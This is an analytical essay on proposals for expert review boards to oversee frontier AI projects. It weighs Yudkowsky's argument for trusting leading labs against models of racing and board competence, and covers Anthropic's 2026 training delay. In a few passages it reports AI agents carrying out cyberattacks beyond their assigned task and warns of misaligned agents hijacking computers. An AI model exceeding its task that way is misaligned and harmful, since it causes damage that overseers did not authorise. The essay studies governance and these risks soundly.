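# Review boards of senior scientists for advanced AI projects

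## What a review board is and who has proposed one for AI

A review board is a standing group of experts that examines projects run by others and can advise on, change or refuse them. Universities and hospitals have used such boards for decades to oversee experiments involving people, animals or altered DNA. Since the early 2000s, lawyers, computer scientists and policy scholars have proposed similar boards for artificial intelligence, usually with scientists as members and often with the power to stop projects they consider too dangerous. The idea has had opponents for just as long. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, objected that it is better to leave the most advanced projects to the judgement of the people running them than to a committee of distinguished scientists.

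In this debate, the "frontier" means the most capable AI systems at a given moment, so a frontier model is ordinary a year or two later. The leading projects are those close enough to the frontier that any of them could be the first to build a dangerous system. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses registration regimes for frontier models. A register gives a government only a list of who is building what, while a review board also judges what they are building.

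"General AI", also called artificial general intelligence, AGI or strong AI, is the older term. McGinnis (2010) defined it in *Accelerating AI* as machines with the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving. A spellchecker is narrow AI because it does one job. Most of the early proposals are about general AI, and the people who made them tended to assume that a machine that reached the human level would soon improve itself well beyond it.

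### Three questions that define a board

A review board for AI could review the research plan, the training run (the long and expensive computation in which a model learns from data) or the release to the public. A board that reviews plans has little evidence because the system does not exist yet. There is plenty of evidence by the time of release, but a board that reviews only releases never sees a model that the developer keeps for its own use.

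Review boards also differ in what they may do. A board may advise the project and rely on its reputation to be heard, withhold the consent the project needs to go ahead, or tell the project how to do its work. The boards that oversee research on human subjects mostly approve or refuse. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) describes the American version. Before starting, a researcher submits a protocol that sets out the purpose of the study, how it will choose its subjects, what it will do to them and how it will obtain their consent. A board of at least five people, one of them from outside the institution, then decides. In September 2019 the US government's register listed 11,913 of these boards.

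Finally, a board may bind one institution, everyone who takes a certain funder's money, or everyone. The main US rule on human subjects is of the second kind, covering projects sponsored by 18 federal agencies and departments. A similar rule for AI would leave a large gap, because the leading projects run mostly on private money. A board that binds everyone needs a statute or a treaty, and a US statute would have to survive the courts. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher (2025) examined licences for AI models and secrecy classification for AI research, two current forms of a power to refuse. They found that the Constitution constrains both, but that models can be regulated even if free speech law gives them some protection.

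Several other kinds of body resemble review boards but are not review boards. A grant panel, such as those of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, chooses which projects to fund, but a scientist it turns down can do the same work with other funding. A testing institute measures what a system can do and reports the result. The UK AI Security Institute does this for frontier models, but the developer decides whether to release the system. An auditor checks an organisation against existing standards. AAALAC International, which accredits laboratories for their care of animals, is close to this type. A company's board of directors can stop anything inside the company, but it is responsible for the project it is judging and has no authority over rivals. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 (he returned within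 a week), but their decisions could not bind Google.

### Floor rules and uniform rules

Boards with real power can impose two kinds of rules. A floor rule sets a minimum that every project must meet and lets each project choose its method. A uniform rule requires every project to use the method the board thinks best.

A model might help someone make a dangerous virus, and a board could address this risk with a floor rule or a uniform rule. Under a floor rule, the board might bar developers from releasing a model until outside biologists have spent a month trying to get such help from it and have failed. One developer could pass by deleting virology papers from the training data, another by training the model to refuse, and a third by running a second program that watches conversations and cuts them off. Under a uniform rule, the board would decide that deletion is the best of these methods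 and require every developer to use it. This would make everyone safer if the board is right, but would leave every developer with the same weakness if it is wrong.

A floor can work as a uniform rule, whatever the board intended, if it is so high that only one known method meets it. But applying the same floor in different countries, such as the United States and China, does not make it a uniform rule in this sense.

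### The early proposals

Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and law professor, made one of the first proposals for a review board in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He wanted a law that would send research projects in specified fields to a federal board on catastrophic risk, which would forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival.

Posner speculated that superintelligent robots might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us" (quoted in The Harvard Crimson). But according to Parson (2007) in *The Big One*, he set such machines aside as decades away and concentrated on asteroids, climate change, bioterrorism and particle accelerator accidents. He thought all four got far less attention than their severity called for, partly because people find such risks hard to think about.

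Posner's accelerator example best shows the problem he expected a board to fix. In 2000 Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, started a collider that might conceivably produce a "strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would convert the matter around it into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Most physicists thought this extremely unlikely, but the groups that assessed the risk were at Brookhaven itself and at CERN, the European accelerator laboratory. Posner held that scientists tend to dismiss worries about harm from their own research, as the Bayesian Investor Blog (2005) noted in a review of the book.

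An older case of the same kind comes from Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, which was about to collide heavy nuclei. Some physicists had speculated in the 1970s that such collisions might create a dense form of matter that would swallow the planet. According to Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, a committee met behind closed doors to decide whether to abandon the experiments. It cleared them in a one-page report in May 1979, about five years after collisions with lighter nuclei had begun. The official who received the report, an associate director of the division concerned, also sat on the committee. When Kapusta later asked the laboratory for a copy, the director's office could not find one. The committee was right, and Kapusta, a nuclear physicist, draws the milder lesson that scientists should explain themselves better to the public. Still,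 one correct answer from an in-house committee is weak evidence that the next one will be correct.

Whether Posner's board would have done better depends on what "undue" means, and his own cost-benefit calculation shows how open to interpretation the word is. He valued the collider's benefits at $250 million a year, which put them about $400 million above its costs over its lifetime. He then valued the loss of humanity at $600 trillion and gave it a chance of 1 in 10 million per year. Over ten years of operation, discounted at 3 percent, the expected loss was roughly $500 million, which left the project with a net loss of $100 million. Parson repeated the calculation with CERN's upper bound for the probability, 1 in 500 million per year. The expected loss fell to $10 million, and the collider was again worth building. A board would have had to choose between these probabilities. Parson thinks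 such a choice depends on how people weigh prudence against the pursuit of knowledge, and that they arrange the figures afterwards to fit.

A board may also have a bias of its own. Besides a board, Posner's book proposed a centre for assessing catastrophic risks, and the Bayesian Investor Blog pointed out that the centre's staff would have some incentive to persuade people of risks in order to justify its existence. The same would presumably apply to his board.

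In the early 2010s, Yampolskiy and Fox made the first detailed case for review boards devoted to AI, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. They modelled the boards on the review of medical research. AI experts trained in the ethical questions that advanced systems raise would read each research proposal and classify it as either narrow AI or work that might lead to full general AI. Narrow work would go ahead, and the rest would face restrictions ranging from supervision and funding limits to a partial or complete ban. The boards would also encourage research on safety measures, as long as its own risks stayed in proportion.

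Yampolskiy and Fox's larger concern was human extinction, since a general AI without carefully designed goals could outcompete humans for the resources they need to survive. They were also concerned that a machine modeled on humans might be able to suffer, which would make some experiments on it wrong in themselves. As evidence that boards work, they cited university ethics review, which they thought had regulated experiments despite weak enforcement powers, and the safety guidelines that biologists drew up for recombinant DNA in 1975, which scientists had largely followed.

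This design depends entirely on the sorting, which looks hard. McGinnis had already objected to an earlier idea, that scientists should renounce dangerous AI research, because they would struggle to predict which discoveries would advance the field. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, supports his point. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages, and a board of this kind would very likely have classified it as narrow.

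Another weakness of a national board is that research can move abroad. In 2013 Wilson, in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, recalled the American physicist Richard Seed, who threatened to take his plan to clone a human to Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it. Wilson also feared that states would race each other and sacrifice safety for speed. He shared Posner's distrust of scientists as judges of the risks of their own work, and cited CERN's assessment of its newer and larger collider as an example.

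He proposed a treaty covering bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, with a body of experts made up of scientists, lawyers, government officials and representatives of civil society. If this body found "reasonable grounds for concern" that a technology's risk exceeded the acceptable level, member states would have to regulate the technology or prohibit it until more research was done. The burden of proof would then shift to the people who wanted to continue. The body could also demand permits, impose total bans, set laboratory rules and punish violators, which makes it the strongest of the boards in these proposals. Member states could override its decisions by a majority or two-thirds vote.

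Wilson contrasted this with the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which had recommended that scientists withhold their findings on how to make bird flu spread through the air. The board had no legal power to make them comply.

Wilson suggested that even when nobody can estimate a probability, the experts could order modest precautions against the worst case. His AI example was an approved failsafe in any superintelligent system that controls weapons. Requiring a failsafe is a floor rule. "Approved" could mean that the experts would judge each developer's own design or that they would give every developer the same one, and the second option would make the rule uniform.

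By the end of the 2010s, many people had called for AI review boards, but hardly anyone had designed one. Jordan, a scholar of public administration, complained about this, and the 2019 proposal is mostly an attempt to supply a design. Jordan thought that earlier review systems had grown out of public fear that researchers were out of step with everyone else, and saw the same fear growing about AI. The closest model seemed to be the biosafety committee, which reviews work with altered DNA and other biological hazards, because it also deals with science whose dangers are poorly understood.

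In Jordan's plan, each institution would have a local committee of at least seven members, including AI experts and at least one outsider, with about the same powers as existing research boards. A federal committee, which Congress would have to authorise, would sit above the local ones. Projects would fall into four risk groups. The lowest would include games that adapt to their players, the second autocorrect and diagnostic software for doctors, the third machines that form emotional bonds with people, and the fourth self-replicating superintelligence. Projects in the lowest group would need little more than a notice to the local committee, while both committees would review the riskiest work in the top two groups.

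Jordan specified that the committee should answer narrow questions about the risk and type of harm, and should not criticise research methods or rule on the overall value of AI research. This aligns the design with the floor rule. The separation might be hard to maintain in practice, because the risk groups depend partly on whether countermeasures exist, and a committee can hardly judge a countermeasure without looking at how the system works. Jordan also listed the failures of older boards, including slow and rigid procedure, stacked membership and capture by powerful interests.

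McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, wanted experts to play a different role. He thought that bans and heavy regulation of AI would fail, because rival states would continue their work and nobody could verify compliance when the research could be done in a garage. His point about rival states has held up better than his point about verification. Frontier training now needs data centres that no college could afford, and these are easier to find than a garage.

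McGinnis proposed that the US government fund AI that would be safe for humans, and that panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists choose the projects, as NIH panels do in medicine. They would look for projects that both advanced AI and had suitable safeguards. A rejected project would get no grant but could still go ahead. He hoped the money would give researchers a reason to take safety seriously, and that safe systems, if they got a head start, could help guard against the others.

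McGinnis preferred panels to rules because, he argued, government does not know enough to write clear requirements for a safe AI project, or even to describe the finished product. This argument is awkward for anyone proposing a board that would prescribe a method. McGinnis still thought that experts could recognise promising work, and he noted that he differed somewhat on this from the Singularity Institute, the research group that Yudkowsky had helped to found, which seemed to want no government involvement at all.

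## The argument for trusting the leading projects

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is mostly about how to design a "Friendly" AI, one that benefits people, does not harm them, and stays that way after improving itself far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky objects to review boards in a few pages near the end. He did not want Congress to turn even his own design into law. He argued that a legislature or committee would enforce whatever guidelines it found most plausible, and the ideas people found plausible in 2001 were mostly versions of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, unbreakable commands that hold a machine in check. Yudkowsky thought such commands missed the problem, because once an AI stops wanting to be Friendly, its designers have already failed.

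He expected a board of prestigious scientists to do no better than Congress. His argument has five premises:

1. The most advanced projects have the brightest researchers.
2. The brightest researchers are the likeliest to make AI safe.
3. A review board helps only where at least one leading project is less competent than the board.
4. The board enforces its ideas on all the other projects too.
5. Obeying a design rule cannot show that a system is safe, since a project can follow the wording without grasping the point.

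He concluded that he would rather trust "the selection process whereby the smartest researchers have the most advanced projects" than a committee of "elderly but distinguished scientists". In that competitive process, which projects lead depends on talent, money and results rather than on a committee's choice.

Premises 1 and 2 give the reason for trusting the leading projects. Premises 3, 4 and 5 only criticize boards, and on their own they show at most that a board would not improve a bad situation. Even with all five premises, the argument is only comparative, since Yudkowsky said the leading projects were more likely to succeed than a committee but did not predict that they would succeed.

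He also argued by analogy that since nobody expects a committee to solve the problem of building AI, nobody should expect one to solve the problem of making it Friendly. The analogy applies to a board that has to find solutions itself, but a board could also check solutions that other people have found. He recommended what he called selective support, which means picking the technology you like and speeding it up. Every extra supporter helps a little, whereas a law does nothing until its backers have enough political power to pass it.

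### Does talent decide who leads?

In 2001 premise 1 was almost self-evident. Computers were weak, AI hardly worked, and a project could get ahead only by having better ideas. Yudkowsky pictured the intelligence needed to build AI as a line, far above any human's intelligence but sinking slowly as computers get faster. Below the line is a row of peaks, one for each of the best projects. The first AI appears when the line reaches the highest peak.

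He also described how this could go wrong. Faster computers reduce the intelligence needed to build an AI, but not the intelligence needed to work out how to make it Friendly. He hoped that early on, people clever enough to build an AI would also be clever enough to make it safe. Later, when building one takes even less intelligence, a project could build an AI that nobody on its staff knows how to make safe. If funding by then matters much more than brains, he wrote, humanity's safety will depend on how widely AI researchers know and accept a workable theory of Friendliness. With vast amounts of hardware, "any good hacker" might manage to build an AI. Premises 1 and 2 would therefore hold only for a time, which is easy to miss because he discusses this in a different part of the chapter from his attack on review boards.

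Competing in advanced AI now plainly takes a lot of money. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. But money has not been enough, as two examples from Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* show. Despite its resources, Meta has never produced a cutting-edge general-purpose model. Elon Musk's xAI built two gigantic data centres in record time, but it kept losing key staff and is handing one of the centres to Anthropic because it cannot make use of it. The leaders still have something that the rest lack and that money does not readily buy. Talent is the obvious candidate, though good management or an early start would produce much the same pattern.

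Imitation is a bigger problem for the premise. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from them. They train on the output of American models, adopt efficiencies that American companies have already proven, and pick up ideas from blog posts, gossip and spies. A project can therefore get near the frontier partly by relying on other people's talent, and it may copy a system's abilities without the care that went into building it.

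### Does talent for building AI carry over to safety?

Premise 2 is somewhat plausible because people who understand how a system works are better placed to see how it will fail. Yudkowsky also thought that even a project in a great hurry would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, so a competent team would lose little by working on safety.

But his own analysis leaves a gap. He listed separately the intelligence needed to create AI, to invent a theory of Friendliness, to apply that theory, and to accept that anyone needs one. A brilliant engineer may never accept the need for one. Similar doubts about whether physicists and biologists can judge their own experiments are why Posner wanted an outside board.

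Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Madison, Wisconsin, made a different objection. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (SIAI was Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), Hibbard (2003) argued that even if the researchers were able and well-meaning, the owners of the largest AIs would choose the AIs' values. He expected the breakthroughs to come from individuals, many of whom would want to serve humanity. But wealthy organisations would hire these people, buy their work or read it in the journals, and governments might seize it. The most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, while a researcher's desktop machine cost $5,000. Corporations would build AIs that pursue profit and governments would build AIs that pursue political and military power, unless a strong public movement pushed through regulation, something like the rules on cars and household chemicals,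 with an agency to monitor development.

Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day, in an email headed *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the danger is that someone will do it by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could just as easily give it a fair set. People who quarrelled over whose values it should have were "fighting over who gets to commit suicide", because none of them knew how to give it any values.

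He agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but for a different reason: with enough computing power, people might "brute-force" an AI without understanding what they were doing, and nobody can brute-force Friendliness. This concession arguably weakens premise 2 more than Hibbard's objection does. If people can build AI without understanding it, then having built the most advanced AI is poor evidence of understanding. Engineers build language models in roughly this way today. They set up a learning procedure and run it on enormous amounts of data, instead of writing out the model's behaviour line by line, and they understand the inner workings of the resulting network only in part.

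The email also listed six assumptions that Yudkowsky thought Hibbard was making, all of which he rejected. Two of them fit the record up to 2026 fairly well. One was that an AI's power depends on its computing resources, with everyone using much the same theory. The other was that AIs enter society gradually, with no single "first" AI, although AI progress may yet become abrupt. But Hibbard's case also required that values be easy to specify and that government workers be able to tell from a design whether it is safe, and Yudkowsky's doubts about both have held up. Hibbard was closer to the truth about who would own the machines, but he overestimated how much control ownership would give, as Yudkowsky recognized.

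### The challenge to name one regulation

Later that month Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the chances of a good outcome if a government tried to enforce it. Yudkowsky said every advocate of AI regulation so far had failed this challenge.

Hibbard (2003), who had admitted to having no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement, replied by email on 29 May. His draft covered any machine that learns and can perform at least a set number of mathematical operations per second, perhaps 10^15. Such a machine would have to start with human happiness as its only "reinforcement value", the thing its learning process rewards. A separate program, trained by experts on human behaviour, would recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language.

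For enforcement he gave two versions:

- In the strict one, only a government project on the lines of the Manhattan Project could build these machines, perhaps with several competing designs inside it.
- In the milder one, private projects could get licences, but inspectors would sit inside their design teams and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that they complied.

In both, the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee a review of every design, so this is effectively a review board of senior scientists. Hibbard also suggested chips that stop working in large clusters unless they have an inspection certificate, and treaties with an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

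The enforcement half of Hibbard's regulation is better than the challenge seems to have anticipated. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants Congress to require something close to Hibbard's embedded inspectors: evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access", as WPXI reported. The rule itself is much weaker. A machine rewarded for happy faces might learn to produce the faces and neglect the happiness, and because the rule is uniform, every project would have had the same flaw. The threshold is also out of date, since a single high-end AI chip now performs more than 10^15 operations a second. Hibbard showed that someone could write an enforceable regulation, but the result is also a fair example of the kind Yudkowsky feared.

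### A race that the best team wins

Hibbard's argument depends on the owners having narrow motives. But competition can make projects careless even if everyone running them would much prefer a safe AI to a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how this happens.

There are n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random, with every value between 0 and some maximum μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

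A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The higher the maximum capability, μ, the more ability counts compared with corner-cutting. Dropping every precaution gains a team one point, which is a lot if capabilities range from 0 to 0.5 and very little if they range from 0 to 20.

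Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s. If one of them shaves a sliver ε off its safety, its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se, the difference between s and s(1 − e), so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. Gain and cost balance at

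s = μ/(en),

or at s = 1 if that figure comes out above 1. The formula also shows why a crowd is dangerous. Extra rivals leave the gain from a small cut where it was, but they shrink the expected cost to the team that makes the cut, because that team is less likely to be the winner.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. If all teams know one another's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up matters, and the best team chooses s = Δ/e. If it chose a higher level, the runner-up would benefit from cutting its own precautions to overtake it.

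In a worked example with five teams, where μ = 2 and e = 0.5, the best team has a capability of 1.7 and the runner-up has 1.4.

- With no knowledge at all, every team chooses s = 2/(0.5 × 5) = 0.8. The best team wins and the chance of disaster is 20%.
- When each team knows only its own capability, the best team chooses 1.7/3, or about 0.57. It wins, with a 43% chance of disaster.
- When all capabilities are public, the gap is 0.3 and the best team chooses 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, for a 40% chance of disaster. To overtake, the runner-up would have to go just below 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of about 0.3. Letting the leader win gives it 0.6 × 0.5, also 0.3, so it has no reason to try.

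Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might draw, with μ still at 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams always raises the risk of disaster. Adding teams usually raises it too, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot to who wins. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many competitors. For example, when μ (the importance of capability) is 4 and e (enmity) is 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

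Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing. Full public knowledge is safer than private knowledge only when enmity and μ are both low. AI companies can test each other's products on the day of release, so public knowledge is probably the closest of the three cases to real life, at least for models on sale.

The result poses a problem for Yudkowsky's argument. The most capable team wins in all three cases, so competitive selection does what he said it would. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is also the most careful team, or ties for it, because s rises with x. But in the worked case that team still took a 43% chance of disaster, because competitive pressure kept it from making full use of its talent for safety.

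He had seen some of this in 2001. He argued that a project that ignored Friendliness would not be much faster as long as there was enough computing power for AI but not vastly more than enough. With vastly more, crude methods would work as well as clever design, safety would take up most of the programmers' effort, and a project that "cheated" would finish first. He wrote that humanity might then survive competition among ten first-rank projects, "but not a hundred".

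The model assumes that a team becomes safer simply by going slower, so it leaves out teams that are bad at safety or wrong about how safe they are. In a comment among LessWrong's posts on the *ai arms race*, a reader suggests that a team may need some safety for its AI to be effective in the real world at all. That seems right for faults that customers notice, but it is less reassuring about faults that appear only once a system is powerful enough to do serious damage. The same reader wanted to add a government regulator. In the model as it stands, requiring every team to meet a minimum safety level, s, would lower the risk without changing who wins, provided that somebody could measure s.

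### What the leading projects did in 2026

The heads of the leading projects now describe their position in similar terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives, can make the risks of AI more acute. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies need to pace the frontier, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

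Anthropic acted on this on 30 November, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced that the company would delay pretraining (the first and most expensive stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment (getting a model to act as people intend), and was not responding to an incident. He would extend the delay if progress by January did not satisfy him. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that dozens of engineers had already moved from work on new capabilities to safety, security and related teams, and that more than 100 other employees were following.

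This is the best recent evidence for premise 2. A leading project saw a danger and gave up time to deal with it, though no board made it do so. Delay is expensive. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who writes that a company earns back much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay shortens that period. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Similarly, in the racing model, when all capabilities are public, the leader can use its lead for safety but not much more time than that.

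The six weeks added very little safety, according to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days for the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities, though Lifland thought this slightly too low. The delay is short mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

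Anthropic's second promise got less attention but may matter more. The company will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimated that following this rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. A delay can also be worth more than the time it adds if the engineers who changed teams find something useful.

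*Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post from Tech Trenches, raises the more basic difficulty that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The post accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had told investors in October, in its filing for the stock market listing, that it had delayed a pretraining run by more than a month. A false statement there would have carried legal risk. But a rival that wanted to match Anthropic's restraint would have to trust the dates, which is a lot to ask in a race.

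Amodei does not think restraint of this kind is enough. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants the government to be able to block both the release of a model and its use inside the company. Lifland supports that power. He expects it to have "many huge problems" but prefers it to trusting the companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. According to Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, more than 1,300 employees, from every US frontier company, have signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. If the brightest researchers are the people to trust, it matters that so many of them are asking for outside help, even if, as a cynic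 will say, established companies often welcome regulation because it burdens newcomers more.

Amodei also speaks openly about how dangerous the technology could soon become. According to The Indian Express, he cited in his September essay an experiment involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. He warned that within six to 12 months, powerful enough misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. He wanted safety research, testing and oversight to have more time to catch up, but did not call for a halt.

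One can read this as support for premise 2, because many people would fail to notice that a system is dangerous. But the premise also requires that the people who notice the danger can make the system safe, and noticing it does not show that they can. Amodei has said that he believes safe AI is possible and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz could find no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or how he would find out if he were wrong.

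### Yudkowsky's change of view

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that stopping AI was impossible. He wrote that growing computing power would bring AI within reach of "noncompliant nations", then smaller groups, and finally a lone hacker in a basement. He suggested that anyone who wanted the whole world to give up computing technology should first try getting it to give up nuclear weapons. Efforts to ban AI, he argued, would only put people who cared less about safety in the lead.

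By 2023 he was asking for nearly what he had ruled out. In a *Time* essay that March, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted a limit on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowered over time as training methods improved. He also wanted governments to track every advanced chip sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Nate Soares, makes the same case at length, and his institute has since drafted a treaty.

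He had also lost faith in the leading projects. OpenAI's plan was to have a future AI work out how to make AI safe, and he wrote in *Time* that this alone ought to make any sensible person panic. He added that Google's DeepMind had no plan. These were the most advanced projects in the world and had some of the field's most talented researchers. That is hard to reconcile with premise 2, but it fits his warning in 2001, which he repeated to Hibbard, that enough computing power would let people build an AI they did not understand.

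None of this persuaded him to support review boards. In 2003 he had told Hibbard that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood enough to write the same guidelines themselves. A limit on computing power avoids that problem because an inspector can count chips without judging whether a design is safe.

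## When a board less able than the best project can still help

Premise 3 sets a low bar for a review board. Yudkowsky required only that the members understand AI safety better than somebody at a leading project, not better than the best researchers or even the average ones. He worried about how much "chaos" the board would cause in all the other projects.

So there are two things to work out: how often a mediocre board has someone to help, and what it does to everyone else.

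### A model with one number per project

Suppose that each of n leading projects has a safety competence between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that the board has competence b. Any one project matches or beats the board with probability 1 − b. All n of them do so with probability (1 − b)^n, so the chance that at least one falls below the board is

1 − (1 − b)^n.

When there are several projects, even a below-average board will nearly always be more competent than at least one of them. A board with b = 0.4 is slightly worse than the average project. The chance that it is more competent than at least one project is 40% with one project, 78% with three, 92% with five and over 99% with ten.

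The board's effect on the other projects depends on its rule. Under a floor rule, projects below b rise to b and the others carry on as before. A project starts below the board with probability b and ends at b, which contributes b² to the average. It starts above the board with probability 1 − b and keeps its own competence, which averages (1 + b)/2. The overall average is therefore (1 + b²)/2, or 0.58 for this board, compared with 0.50 with no board. Under a uniform rule, every project uses the board's method and ends at 0.40, so the same board lowers the average.

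The average hides part of the story. For five projects and b = 0.4, the expected values are:

| | No board | Floor rule | Uniform rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average project | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Worst of the five | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Best of the five | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

If one project's failure is enough to harm everyone (a weakest-link case), the row for the worst project matters most, and even the uniform rule is far better than nothing there. If one project's success is enough to benefit everyone (a best-shot case), the uniform rule loses half of what the best project knew. The floor rule does well in both rows. This comparison doesn't consider whether projects that share a method also fail together, which would be another reason against the uniform rule.

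In this model, a floor rule can never lower the average, however poor the board is, because b²/2 is never negative. This result is unrealistically favorable and comes from the model's assumptions.

### What the board has to be able to see

The most important assumption is that the board can tell which projects are below its own level. Suppose instead that it sorts each project correctly with probability q, and that every project it marks as deficient, rightly or wrongly, ends up at the board's level. For b = 0.4, the average competence is then 0.55 if the board is right 90% of the time and 0.45 if it is guessing. The board must be right about 69% of the time to avoid lowering the average. This is well above half because a project wrongly marked as deficient loses 0.3 on average, while one rightly marked gains only 0.2, and more projects are above the board's level than below it.

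A board might do better than this if its mistakes fall mostly on projects close to its own level, where a wrong decision does little harm. Yudkowsky expected the opposite. He thought people bent on restraining an AI would see almost every feature of his design as a "loophole", including the AI's ability to modify itself. If he was right about how less able judges react to unfamiliar work, the board's mistakes would fall mostly on the projects furthest ahead of it.

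The model also assumes that a weak project can comply, which contradicts premise 5. Yudkowsky's example was a law requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code in self-contained parts. Some would write code that looks modular but probably isn't. Such a project would satisfy the board without improving. A board that can only refuse projects avoids this problem, but it may refuse all of them. With three projects and b = 0.4, there is a 6% chance that none reaches the board's level.

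Whether a board can help also depends on the spread of competence among the leading projects. Premises 1 and 2 together claim that competition keeps incompetent projects out of the lead. If it keeps out every project below 0.3, the chance that a board at 0.4 has at least one project to help falls from 78% to 37% with three projects, and from over 99% to 79% with ten. If it keeps out every project below 0.4, the chance is zero however many projects there are. The dispute is therefore about how many leading projects there are and how incompetent the worst of them is.

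### How many leading projects there are

On a strict count, there are three leading projects. Zvi Mowshowitz's November survey of the field, *AI #195*, described Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as the model for the hardest tasks. It placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Fable on one broad index of ability and slightly behind on another. Google also had new models.

The other developers are harder to rank. Alibaba released Qwen4 Max in the same period, and several other Chinese companies and Mistral in France publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), which summarises the International AI Safety Report, put open-weight models less than a year behind the best proprietary ones. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies were six to seven months behind. But Mowshowitz assumed in *AI #197*, in December,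 that the closed American models have a large lead in capability. These descriptions are compatible, since half a year is a long time in this field.

About three projects matter if the worry is who will be first to build a dangerous system, or perhaps four or five if one includes Meta and xAI for their resources. If the worry is that anyone will build one, the projects behind them count too, for a total of about ten, because a dangerous system is no safer if it arrives six months later. Yudkowsky wrote that the more projects are roughly equal at the front, the more necessary it becomes for the whole field to take safety seriously.

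### How far their practice differs

Nobody measures safety competence directly. The available substitutes are tests of how a developer's models behave and grades that outsiders give to its precautions.

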